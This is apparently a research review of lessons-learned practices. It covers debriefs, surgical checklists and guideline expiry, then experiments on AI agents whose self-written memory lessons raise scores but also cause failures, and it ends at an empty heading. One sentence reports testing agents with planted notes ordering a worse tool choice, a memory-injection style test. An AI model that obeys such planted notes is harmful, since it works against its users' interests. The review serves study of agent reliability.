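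Finally, Aha and colleagues compared plans made with lessons to plans made without any. They had wanted to compare their tool with an ordinary search tool, but found it hard to simulate a person searching. So the experiment offers no direct evidence that delivering lessons at the point of decision works better than search. The case for delivering them that way rests mostly on common sense, since people don't have to remember that a lesson exists. But the decision has to take place in software, and somebody has to work out the task and conditions for every lesson, which the researchers say takes considerable effort.

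### What debriefs improve

A debrief, which the US Army calls an after-action review, usually covers what people expected to happen, what happened, what went well or badly and why, and what to do differently. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples from 31 studies, covering 2,136 people or teams, and found that debriefs improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). Measuring the effect in standard deviations lets researchers combine studies that scored performance in different ways.

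Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe this as an improvement of about 25 percent. Their percentages match a change in rank. With a debrief, someone who would otherwise have scored in the middle of a group that had none would score better than about 75 percent of that group. The 25 percent figure does not mean that a surgical team would make a quarter fewer mistakes.

Three samples had unusually large effects, between 2.8 and 4.7 standard deviations, which the researchers could not explain. Without them, the average falls to 0.54. That is still impressive for a discussion that lasted 18 minutes on average, although most studies held more than one discussion.

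*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) combined 61 studies covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, and found a larger average effect, 0.79. The two averages are not directly comparable because this one includes outcomes besides performance, such as knowledge and attitudes. The two analyses also differ on which features of a debrief matter.

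| Feature | Tannenbaum and Cerasoli | Keiser and Arthur |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | 0.75 with, 0.25 without | Depends on who takes part and what they review |
| Video or other objective record | 0.66 with, 0.62 without | Consistently helps |
| Structure | 0.69 high, 0.54 medium | More structure helps in the military but makes little difference in healthcare |
| Aligning the debrief with the team or the individual | Helps | Consistently helps |

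The advantage of a facilitator looks large in the 2013 analysis, but only two samples lacked one. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child welfare agencies of Keiser and Arthur's findings, reports that teams did better when they led their own debriefs, while individuals did better when an expert led.

Participants may not be good judges of how well a debrief works. In *Facilitator-guided vs self-guided debriefing in immersive virtual reality paediatric emergency training*, a randomized pilot study from 2026, participants with a facilitator gave their debriefs higher ratings for effectiveness than self-guided participants did, but teamwork improved by similar amounts in both groups. This is a reason for some caution about the MarineOrg workshops, where the evidence of better lessons was mainly the opinion of the knowledge manager involved.

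The one feature that both analyses favor is alignment, which means that a debrief meant to improve a team involves the whole team and discusses how it works together. For debriefs aimed at the team, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found an effect of 1.20 on team performance but only 0.41 on members' individual performance. However, two of the three extreme results were among the team measurements, and without them the effect on team performance falls to 0.55.

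Most of this evidence comes from training. Forty of the 46 samples in the 2013 analysis used simulated tasks. The six from real work had an average effect of 0.56, which is encouraging but comes from little data. Many studies did not assign people to debriefs at random. In 29 of the samples, researchers only compared the same people before and after, so practice could explain some of the improvement. It is unlikely to explain most of it, because the samples with a separate control group showed an effect at least as large.

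The main limitation of these studies for a lessons-learned system is that they measured how much debriefs helped the people who took part. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli define a debrief as active learning, so they excluded studies in which a coach simply told people how to improve. Someone reading a database entry is also simply told what to do. A team could get the full benefit of a debrief without writing anything down, and any write-up could still be useless to everyone else. Debriefs are therefore worth holding even if nobody reads the results, but their success is not evidence that the written lessons work.

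### Surgical checklists

A checklist turns lessons into steps in a procedure. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud at three points: before anesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, the team confirms that the patient has received any necessary antibiotics in the previous hour, and that the nurse has counted the sponges, in case one is still inside the patient.

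Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, introduced the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, from Tanzania to Canada. The death rate fell by almost half. Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist, and from July 2010 Ontario's government required hospitals to publish how often they used it. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared results at 101 hospitals before and after each adopted a checklist and found little change.

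| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or procedures | 7,688 | 215,711 |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5%, 0.8% | 0.71%, 0.65% |
| Complications, before and after | 11.0%, 7.0% | 3.86%, 3.82% |
| How the checklist arrived | A local leader at each hospital, training, and a visit from the researchers | Mandatory public reporting, with no requirement for team training |

The Ontario result rules out anything close to the halving of deaths in the earlier study, but it leaves room for a moderate benefit from checklists. After adjusting for differences between patients, Urbach and colleagues estimated that the odds of death fell by 9 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 20 percent fall to a 3 percent rise. If the checklist caused the whole drop in the death rate from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, it prevented about 64 deaths among the 106,370 procedures in the later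 period.

Bryce Taylor and three other supporters of the checklist objected in *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!* (Longwoods, 2014). Two of the four had led Toronto's part in the eight-hospital study, and the other two worked for the Scottish government, which had its own checklist program.

They argued that the researchers had looked too early, since the Ontario data began only three months after each hospital adopted the checklist. But in the eight-hospital study, data collection resumed in the first week of checklist use. If a week was long enough for a large effect there, three months should have been long enough in Ontario. Urbach and colleagues also got similar results with longer and shorter intervals.

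The figures don't support another suggestion from Taylor's group, that a benefit for higher-risk patients was obscured because many operations were low-risk. Death rates fell from 4.51 to 4.12 percent among emergency patients and from 1.71 to 1.58 percent among patients who stayed in the hospital. These relative reductions of about 8 or 9 percent are much the same as for everyone else, and neither is statistically significant.

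Their best objection was that nobody had audited whether staff really used the checklist. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in at least 98 percent of operations after June 2010, but Taylor, a former surgeon-in-chief, recalled surgeons who had to be reminded repeatedly to take it seriously. At a Dutch hospital where the checklist was mandatory, staff completed it fully in only 39 percent of operations. A nurse who ticks a box in passing meets the requirement without really using the checklist, much like the NASA manager who searched the database to be able to say so.

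The eight-hospital study has weaknesses of its own. It was also a before-and-after comparison, with no hospitals that went without the checklist, although Taylor's group called it controlled. Haynes and colleagues recorded whether staff carried out six of the safety steps. The share of patients who got all six rose from 34 to 57 percent, which could explain why complications fell. But at one hospital, complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent even though staff had already carried out all six steps for 94 percent of patients and continued at the same rate. Something else must explain that drop. It could have been better teamwork, since the checklist also made staff introduce themselves and discuss the operation, or chance, or the extra care people take when they know they are being studied.

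Taylor and colleagues also mention a Canadian hospital group that had four wrong-side operations in the year before the checklist and none in the year after. Urbach and colleagues point out that with thousands of hospitals adopting checklists, many will see improvements by chance, and that studies reporting success are more likely to be published. Of 101 hospitals in Ontario, six had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist and three had significantly more. About five would be expected to show a significant change in one direction or the other by chance alone.

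Later research has not settled the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviewed 25 studies and found inconsistent improvement. In Urbach, Dimick and colleagues' *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019), two critics debated two of the checklist's developers. The critics knew of one published randomized trial, conducted at two hospitals. It found fewer complications but no statistically significant reduction in deaths, and excluded patients whose teams had not complied with the checklist. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a 2024 review, covers 13 studies, none randomized.

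The checklist's developers could point to better results where hospitals got help. In South Carolina, deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22 percent in hospitals that completed a voluntary program of coaching and team training, but not in the state's other hospitals. But hospitals that finish a voluntary program are probably better run to begin with. Scotland is a stronger example because its program was mandatory as well as carefully supported. Deaths after surgery fell by 39 percent there, with no such fall among patients who did not have operations. England's health service required the checklist early on without much support, and staff filled in the forms but used the checklist properly only in some places.

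The critics still encourage hospitals to use the checklist because it improves teamwork, and the developers accept that its effect can't be separated from the effect of the training. They disagree mainly about how much of the benefit comes from the list itself. On either view, writing a lesson into a procedure brings it to people's attention but doesn't ensure that they act on it. Nearly all of Ontario's hospitals ran some kind of educational program with the checklist, so a little training may not be enough either.

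### When advice goes out of date

Procedures and databases can also keep advice for too long. NASA's database kept its entries indefinitely. One remedy is to give each lesson an expiry date. Clinical guidelines offer some evidence on how long a lesson should last, because researchers can check a guideline against newer studies.

In 2001 Paul Shekelle and colleagues reviewed 17 guidelines that a US health agency had sponsored in the 1990s. They searched for new evidence and asked experts, including members of the original panels, what had changed. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the researchers could not decide about the last. They estimated that half of such guidelines would be out of date after 5.8 years, and recommended reassessing them every three years.

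In 2014, Laura Martínez García and colleagues checked whether 113 recommendations from four Spanish guidelines were still valid. A single recommendation is closer in size to a lesson than a whole guideline is. About 92 percent of the recommendations were still valid after one year, 81 percent after three and 78 percent after four. The researchers screened more than 39,000 references to find the 69 that mattered.

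Given these figures, an expiry date should probably prompt a recheck of the lesson, not its deletion, because deleting every recommendation after three years would have removed about four good ones for each bad one. But rechecking takes a lot of work, and an organization whose reviewers can't keep up with new lessons will struggle to recheck old ones. A sensible compromise is to recheck the lessons that people use most or that could do the most damage if wrong.

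Lessons may also go out of date at very different speeds. A warning that pipes can freeze in cold weather will stay true, but advice about a piece of software can be wrong after the next update. Neither study tested whether expiry dates lead to better decisions.

### How well each practice held up

The table lists the practices for which there is some evidence. The last column rates how well the evidence supports the stated result, not whether the practice is a good idea.

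| Practice | Type of evidence | Result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave lessons in a searchable database | Surveys and audits, mainly of NASA | Many intended users don't search, and most who do report little help | High for NASA, moderate elsewhere |
| Have a committee validate lessons | Audit of NASA's ten centers | Four centers had no committee and a fifth bypassed its own | High that review lapsed; the quality of the remaining reviews is unknown |
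| Collect lessons at milestones | Survey of project managers | Organizations that did so rated themselves as more successful | Low |
| Collect lessons in facilitated workshops | Comparison at one company | A manager judged the lessons better than those from an online template | Low |
| Send lessons out | Randomized trial of public-health messages | People remembered less of each message when they got more of them | Moderate for memory; behavior untested |
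| Show lessons at the point of decision | Simulation with 100 evacuation plans | Plans were about 18 percent faster than with no lessons | Low |
| Hold debriefs | Two meta-analyses, mostly of training | Participants improved by roughly 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations | Moderate to high for participants; benefit to others untested |
| Write lessons into a checklist, with training and support | Before-and-after studies, some with comparison groups | Deaths fell by 22 to 47 percent | Moderate that results improved, low that the checklist was the cause |
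| Require a checklist without much support | Before-and-after study of 101 hospitals | No clear change in deaths or complications | High that there was no large, quick benefit |
| Set expiry dates | Studies of clinical guidelines | About a fifth of recommendations were out of date after three years | Moderate that advice ages this fast in medicine; effect on decisions untested |

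## Experiments on agents that reuse lessons they wrote

Aha's group had to simulate a military planner, but researchers who study AI agents can test the agents themselves. They give an agent the same tasks with and without its lessons, repeat this as often as their budget allows, and read everything the agent did. In these experiments, the lessons often raise an agent's average score but also make it fail some tasks it could do without them.

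### Gain and regression

An average score can hide tasks that an agent fails because of its memory. Suppose an agent without memory solves 80 of 100 tasks. With memory, it solves 10 of the 20 it used to fail but fails 8 of the 80 it used to solve. Its score rises from 80 to 82, but anyone who relied on it for one of those eight tasks is worse off.

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, therefore measured the two effects separately. Gain is the share of previously failed tasks that the agent solves with memory. Regression is the share of previously solved tasks that it fails with memory:

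gain = P(*M* = 1 | *B* = 0)

regression = P(*M* = 0 | *B* = 1)

*B* is 1 if the agent solved the task in at least two of three runs without memory, and 0 otherwise. *M* is 1 if it solved the task in a given run with memory. P is the probability of what comes before the bar, given what comes after it. In the example, gain is 10/20, or 50 percent, and regression is 8/80, or 10 percent.

Regression also includes failures that memory did not cause, because agents vary from run to run. An agent that solves a task 90 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of solving it at least twice in three tries, which counts as solved, but it will still fail the task one time in ten. To measure this effect, Lee and colleagues ran their agent again without memory, and it failed 9.7 percent of the tasks it had previously solved. A memory method with a regression of 9.7 percent may therefore have caused none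 of those failures.

### The WikiTrace experiment

Lee and colleagues built a memory system called WikiTrace and compared it with other methods on five benchmarks (sets of test tasks). In ALFWorld, the agent does household chores in a text game. In ScienceWorld, it does simple science experiments, and in PlanCraft, it crafts objects in Minecraft. In AppWorld, it does everyday tasks using apps for messages, shopping and payments. In the retail part of τ³-bench, it handles orders for a simulated customer. The researchers divided the benchmarks into eight suites with 821 test tasks in total.

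The agent, which ran on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, first attempted 38 to 54 training tasks per benchmark without memory. Each method then generated lessons from the same records of these runs, with success or failure as the only feedback. The memory did not change after that.

Three of the methods were Agent Workflow Memory, ReasoningBank and ExpeL, which the researchers adapted to these conditions. A fourth, Insights Only, gave the agent up to three short lessons from every training run. WikiTrace gave it the same lessons, each with links to a summary and the full record of the run it came from. The task counts below are averages over three trials.

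| Method | Average score | Solved, of 172 tasks previously failed | Failed, of 649 tasks previously solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 | – | – |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 81.6 | 61 | 53 |
| ReasoningBank | 81.7 | 66 | 53 |
| ExpeL | 80.3 | 62 | 64 |
| Insights Only | 87.0 | 98 | 39 |
| WikiTrace | 90.2 | 113 | 26 |

With ExpeL, the agent's average score rose slightly, although it lost about as many tasks as it gained. The two measures can differ because the average weights each suite equally and ScienceWorld gives credit for partly finished tasks. On three of the eight suites, the agent scored lower with ExpeL than with no memory.

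Averaged over the suites, regression was 6.5 percent for Insights Only and 4.5 percent for WikiTrace. Both figures are below the 9.7 percent from rerunning the agent without memory, so on balance these lessons made the agent more dependable on tasks it could already do. The lessons may still have caused it to fail some of those tasks. For example, regression would be 4.5 percent if the lessons prevented 7 percentage points of chance failures and caused 1.8 points of new ones. Regression for the three older methods was about the same as for rerunning, or higher.

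Many studies of agent memory compare one run with memory to one run without, which makes their results hard to trust. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, ran the same agent three times on 180 web tasks. The best and worst runs differed by 4.4 percentage points without memory and by 7.8 points with the ReasoningBank memory system. Random differences early in a run affect which lessons the agent writes, and those lessons affect later tasks. A three-point improvement in a single comparison could easily be due to chance.

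### Why agents failed tasks they could already do

To separate harm caused by memory from chance failures, Lee and colleagues looked at tasks that the agent solved in all three runs without memory but failed with memory. There were 355 such failures across the five methods. They used an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to compare each failed run with a successful run of the same task, look for the step where the two diverged, and judge whether a lesson was responsible.

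| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The lesson was wrong | 70 (20%) | A lesson stated that a task was finished once an object lay beside a lit lamp, but the agent had to be holding the object |
| The lesson was sound but did not cover the task | 41 (12%) | A lesson covered contacts who ask for information by text. The agent applied it to a contact who wanted an order placed, and sent a text nobody had asked for |
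| The agent misused a sound lesson | 45 (13%) | A lesson stated that the items in an order can be changed only once. The agent concluded that it could change the address several times |
| The agent missed a better lesson | 28 (8%) | The agent followed a lesson about searching contacts and overlooked one about reading every page of results, so it found five of six friends |
| No link to any lesson | 171 (48%) | The agent added money to a payment account before paying someone, which the task did not call for |

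Of the 184 failures linked to a lesson, 114 involved a sound lesson. A reviewer who rejected every false lesson and approved every true one would therefore have prevented at most 70 of the 355 failures. Clearer scope conditions might have prevented some of the 41 failures in which the lesson did not cover the task.

The kind of failure depended on how the method wrote its lessons. Wrong lessons caused 31 of ExpeL's 101 failures but only 2 of the 68 with Agent Workflow Memory, which stores routines from successful runs. A routine that has worked before is seldom plainly false, but in 24 cases the agent used one badly or where it did not apply.

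The lamp lesson shows how a model can draw a false rule from a success. ExpeL wrote the rule from several successful runs. In one, a pencil lay next to the lamp on the desk when the agent turned the lamp on, but the task did not end until four turns later, when the agent picked up the pencil. The model that wrote the lesson was given the run's outcome but had to guess which action had mattered. Anyone who checked the lesson against the record of this run could have seen the error.

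These counts are rough. The judge relied heavily on the agent's written reasoning, which may not be what drove its choice. It also put a failure under "no link" unless the agent referred to a lesson or visibly followed the lesson's steps, so it could miss a subtler influence. Lee and colleagues checked how well two AI judges agreed on a related task, explaining why an agent opened a run record and what the record changed. The judges' agreement scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers report no such check for the 355 failures.

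People find this kind of sorting difficult too. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), experts independently marked the step where an agent's failure began, and their initial agreement was 0.64 on a similar scale. Telling a wrong lesson from a misused one is probably at least as hard.

### What links to the run record changed

WikiTrace's agent starts a task with all the lessons and a list of the three most similar past runs. It is instructed to open a lesson's source if the lesson lacks a necessary detail, came from a failed run or contradicts another lesson, and to look again whenever an action fails.

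In one PlanCraft task, a lesson from a failed run ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. The agent with WikiTrace opened the record of the successful run, saw that the procedure had worked and completed the task. The agent with the same lessons but no records followed the wrong lesson and failed.

The links improved both measures. Regression fell from 6.5 to 4.5 percent, and the gain over rerunning without memory rose from 27 to 35 points. Wrong or out-of-scope lessons caused 13 of the categorized failures with WikiTrace, compared with 26 with Insights Only. WikiTrace cost about 17 percent more per task. With a different model, GLM-5.3-Flash, it again had the highest average on the three suites tested, but its lead over Insights Only was just 1.8 points.

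Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to the agent's access to the records, but WikiTrace also added instructions to check lessons. On the three text games, WikiTrace beat Insights Only even in runs where the agent opened no record, and in those runs the agent reported using 19 to 28 percent fewer lessons. The instructions may have made the agent more selective by warning it that a lesson might need checking. Giving a third group the same warning without the records would show how much the records contributed.

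Links seem most valuable for lessons from failures. On PlanCraft and ScienceWorld, the agent did better with lessons from failed runs alone than with lessons from successful runs alone, so failed runs are worth keeping. But without links, lessons from failures also led to the highest regression, 9.3 percent on PlanCraft and 9.4 percent on ScienceWorld. Links reduced these figures to 7.1 and 8.9 percent.

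A link can help only if the record contains evidence against the lesson. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a game in which a control works in opposite directions on levels 4 and 5. In all three runs, Claude Opus 5 noted the direction on level 4 and wrongly relied on it on level 5. The record of level 4 would have confirmed the note, because the note was true on that level. In two runs, the agent then rewrote its program so that the direction had to be set afresh each time, and on level 6 it worked out the right direction within a few actions. In the third run, it only corrected the direction, and it failed again when the control switched back.

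WikiTrace's memory was also small enough for the agent to read every lesson before each task. An agent with thousands of lessons would have to search for the right ones, as NASA's managers did. Most of the tasks came from games and simulations with fixed rules, so a lesson that was true in training was still true in the test.

### Lessons written after bad luck

People who judge a decision by its result can mistake bad luck for a bad choice. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether AI models make a similar mistake when they write lessons, and whether those lessons then lead to worse decisions.

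The experiment used 256 invented settings. Each had a recurring job, such as exporting sales records or sending invoices, and two tools that could do it. A log showed how reliable each tool had been. In one setting, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. The tools cost the same, and the difference in reliability was always large enough that the better tool would still be the better choice after one more failure.

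The main test had three steps:

1. A model read the record of a run in which an agent chose the better tool because of its reliability and got a temporary error. The researcher had decided in advance that this run would fail.
2. The model wrote a lesson from the run, following the instructions that ReasoningBank uses after failures.
3. A new session of the same model saw the log, the result of the previous run and the lesson. It then chose which tool to use first in the next run.

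For comparison, in other sessions the model saw either an irrelevant note or a lesson it had written after the better tool succeeded. Nakayashiki tested 11 models and finalized the analysis plan before collecting the results.

After the better tool failed by chance, the models chose the worse tool in 11.6 percent of cases when given the lesson from that failure. The rate was 0.4 percent with either the irrelevant note or the lesson from a success. The lesson contained no evidence about the tools that the model did not already have, so it should have made no difference.

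Not all of these choices were clear mistakes. In half the settings, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, and the lesson made the model choose the worse tool about 4 percentage points more often. In the other half, the increase was about 18 points, but there it was reasonable to suspect that a tool that had just failed was still broken.

The effect on an agent's overall work would also be smaller than 11.6 percent. The better tool failed in 7 to 20 percent of its runs, depending on the setting. If the lesson matters only after such a failure, it would change roughly 1 or 2 percent of all decisions.

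One lesson, by the model Qwen 3.8 Max, advised switching to the other backup tool immediately if the first one fails during a run. This is sensible advice for rescuing a run in progress, but in the next session, the agent applied it to a new run and started with the worse tool. A reviewer would have had little reason to reject the lesson, since the harm came from using it in a situation it did not describe. A lesson by Claude Opus 5.5 had a better conclusion: "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)."

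### Differences between models and instructions

After a failure, ReasoningBank prompts the model to explain why the run failed and how to prevent similar failures, which assumes that somebody did something wrong. Nakayashiki tried two alternatives. The first added three sentences asking the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew at the time, and to recommend a different action only if it was not. The second used one set of instructions for both successes and failures, and let the model answer that nothing needed to change.

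The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one.

| Model | Standard instructions | Added note on judging the decision | Same instructions for all results | Irrelevant note instead of a lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
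| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

Three models never chose the worse tool in this situation, while Qwen chose it in more than a third of cases. Each model read its own lessons, so the experiment can't show whether the three models wrote better lessons or were better at ignoring bad ones. A company that switches its agent to another model can't assume that the agent's memory will work as before.

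Both alternatives reduced the average, and the one that used the same instructions for all results reduced it more. But that version made two changes at once, and neither alternative clearly helped Mistral Large 4. Nakayashiki tested both alternatives only on failures that meant nothing. Instructions that encourage a model to dismiss failures could do harm when a tool really has broken, which is when a lesson would be most useful.

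Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 almost never followed a planted note with an unexplained order to use the worse tool on every run. Yet both sometimes chose that tool after reading lessons they had written themselves. A developer who tests an agent only with planted orders could wrongly conclude that its memory is safe.

Lucky successes had no such effect. When the worse tool happened to succeed, the models chose it next time in 0.4 percent of cases with the resulting lesson and 0.3 percent with the irrelevant note. This may be because they could plainly see from the log that the other tool was better. An agent that deletes a folder without checking for a backup, and happens to do no harm, usually has no record of how often that goes wrong. So the experiment doesn't rule out that agents learn bad habits from near misses.

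The lesson mattered only when models also read about the failure. When they read the same lesson after the better tool had succeeded, they chose the worse tool in 0.2 percent of cases. Part of the effect may therefore come from reading about one failure twice. The settings were also simple and artificial, with two tools and a single choice, and they don't show how often real agents face such a choice.

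### Errors that build up as memory grows

Nakayashiki's models read one lesson once, but an agent in regular use keeps adding to its memory, and one mistake can lead to more. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that agents closely imitate past runs that resemble the current task, including the errors in those runs.

One study compared agents that stored every run with agents that kept a small, fixed set of examples. Storing everything lowered accuracy from 16.9 to 13.0 percent on questions about hospital records and from 40.5 to 32.5 percent on a driving task, but made almost no difference in detecting attacks on a computer network. Storing only the runs that matched known correct answers raised accuracy to 38.9 percent on the hospital questions and 50.9 percent on the driving task. However, few deployed agents have known correct answers to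 check their runs against, and the main experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model than current ones.

Memory can deteriorate even when all the experience behind it is correct. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 a set of 19 visual puzzles that it could solve without memory. The model went through the set repeatedly, receiving the correct solutions and updating its lessons after every puzzle. After ten rounds it solved only 10 of the 19. When it instead wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved all 19 after 50 rounds.

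Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times with 33 puzzles. Average accuracy was 58.5 percent without memory, 55.1 percent after one round of lessons and 38.5 percent after ten rounds. They also note that after one round, the model failed a third of the puzzles in all ten runs, though it had solved each of them at least once without memory. That comparison is less convincing, because they seem to have picked puzzles that had been solved at least once, and a few would probably go unsolved in any new set of runs. This selection is less likely to explain the fall from 55.1 to 38.5 percent, since the model had memory in both cases.

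They then changed what the model could do when it updated its lessons.

| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons, without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the original records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Figures from Zhang and colleagues suggest that letting the model see earlier lessons did more harm than letting it rewrite them, although the researchers call rewriting the most damaging step. Accuracy rose by about 7 points when the model could no longer rewrite lessons and by another 20 when it could no longer see them. A model that reads an old mistake while writing a new lesson may build on it.

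Repeated updates also removed the conditions that limited when a lesson applied. In ALFWorld, lessons about moving an object became so general that they misled the agent on tasks where it had to clean the object first. In a sequence of 15 ScienceWorld tasks, overgeneralized lessons accumulated about five times as fast in a memory covering every task up to that point as in memories written for one task at a time, according to an AI judge.

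Newer models that managed their own memory also improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent without memory, reached 80 percent at its best and fell to 68 percent after 400 steps. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 28 to 40 to 18 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 40 to 58 to 48 percent, so it still finished above its score without memory. Some of each decline is probably chance, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. With 50 test puzzles, each puzzle is worth two points.

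The order of tasks matters too. Ye and colleagues found that ReasoningBank improved an agent's score on web tasks by 1.5 points in the usual order, which starts with easier tasks, but lowered it by 4.5 points when they shuffled the tasks. Some of the lessons were to use a website's programming interface, although the agent could only use a browser. This is good advice for many agents, so a reviewer would notice the problem only if they knew which tools this agent had.

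A bad lesson may come back after it is deleted. While the lesson is in memory, the agent acts on it, and those actions go into new run records. A model that later reads those records can write the same lesson again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this "error reproduction".

The researchers found suggestive evidence that bad lessons can lead an agent to write more bad lessons. They flagged lessons that were associated with lower success rates, then looked at new lessons written from runs in which the agent had seen a flagged one. In most of the six settings, these new lessons were more likely to be flagged too. But hard tasks could explain both the old flag and the new one, and the researchers don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

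In a separate test on 30 tasks, correct lessons helped more than wrong ones hurt. The agent solved 7 tasks with no lessons, 12 with correct ones and 6 with wrong ones. The test was small and measured only immediate effects, so it could not detect errors that take time to build up.

Wang and colleagues also compared storing lessons with storing run records, and the records did better in seven of nine settings. In their own method, the agent keeps the records, writes advice for the task at hand when that seems useful, and throws the advice away afterwards. This method's average success rate was 59.9 percent, compared with 53.5 percent for stored records and 49.0 percent for stored lessons.

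Records have their own risks, since Xiong's agents copied mistakes from them. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which run records, but not short lessons, made an agent worse at new tasks. Records are also much longer than lessons, so an agent can read fewer of them before each task, and a human reviewer can also read fewer.

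## Tests of ways to check an agent's lesson before it is kept

One bad lesson may lead an agent to write others, so the best time to catch it is before it enters memory. An admission test is a check that a proposed lesson must pass before the agent keeps it. A developer can test the lesson on other tasks, or have another AI model or a person review it. Researchers have measured how well trial runs and AI reviewers work. The evidence on people is mostly about how well they write guidance for agents, and someone who writes good guidance may still be poor at spotting a false lesson.

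### Broad lessons and the harm they do

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, first measured what happens when an agent keeps its lessons unchecked. After each task, the agent summed up what it had learned in a free-form note. The researchers then compared the agent with and without the note on four groups of tasks:

- the original task and small variations on it;
- tasks with the same underlying pattern but different details;
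- look-alike tasks, which resemble the original but call for different behavior;
- tasks the agent had solved in the past.

Many notes helped on tasks with the same pattern but did harm on look-alike tasks. The researchers scored how clearly each note stated when it applied, and found that vague notes did much more harm than specific ones, both on look-alikes and on tasks the agent could already do. Errors built up as the agent added more notes, even when it kept only those that had improved its performance on the original task.

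A specific note applies to fewer tasks, so it has fewer chances to do harm, which could explain part of the difference. But the researchers also rewrote notes that were both useful and harmful, giving them a narrower condition. Many of these became safer and stayed useful, so the missing scope condition was probably a cause of the harm.

### Treating a lesson as a prediction

Tang and colleagues' remedy, Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution, treats each lesson as a prediction that trial runs can refute. A model has to write the lesson in four parts. One of their examples is about booking flights:

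- *Precondition:* the user asks for a round trip and gives the origin, destination and dates.
- *Change in behavior:* before searching, set the trip type to "round trip" and fill in both dates.
- *Expected effect:* the search contains both dates and the round-trip setting.
- *Verification:* a program inspects the booking database.

The agent then uses the lesson temporarily on 40 tasks. The lesson should help on eight of them. Another 16 are mostly look-alikes, including cases close to the edge of the lesson's precondition, and the last 16 are tasks the agent already solves. Some of the tasks come from past runs, and others are variations or new tasks that a model wrote.

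Let Δ(*x*) be the agent's score on task *x* with the lesson minus its score without it, where scores run from 0 to 1. The system calculates three numbers:

*G* = average of Δ(*x*) over the tasks the lesson should help

*F* = share of look-alikes where the score falls or the expected effect is missing

*D* = average loss of score on tasks already solved, counting any improvement as zero

The system keeps the lesson if *G* ≥ 0.03, *F* ≤ 0.05 and *D* ≤ 0.01. If the lesson helps enough but fails on *F* or *D*, the system looks for a narrower precondition that would exclude the failures. If it finds one, it rewrites the lesson and retests it once. Otherwise it rejects the lesson.

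In an invented example, a coding agent finds that a test failed because the database was not running, and writes, "If a test fails, start the database and run the test again." After the first trial, the system narrows the precondition to failures with a database connection error. Suppose the agent attempts each task once and only the score matters.

| | No lesson | First version | Narrowed version |
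|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tasks where a test needs the database | 3 solved | 7 solved | 6 solved |
| 16 look-alikes, where a test fails for another reason | 12 solved | 8 solved | 12 solved |
| 16 tasks already solved | 16 solved | 15 solved | 16 solved |
| *G* | | 4/8 = 0.50 | 3/8 = 0.38 |
| *F* | | 4/16 = 0.25 | 0 |
| *D* | | 1/16 = 0.06 | 0 |
| Decision | | Narrow and retest | Keep |

The first version helped a lot on the tasks it was meant for, so a developer who tested only for benefit would have kept it. The narrowed version gives up a little of that benefit and does no damage. One failure in 16 is 6.25 percent, which exceeds the limit, so a lesson has to pass every look-alike task when each gets a single attempt.

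### What the trial runs caught

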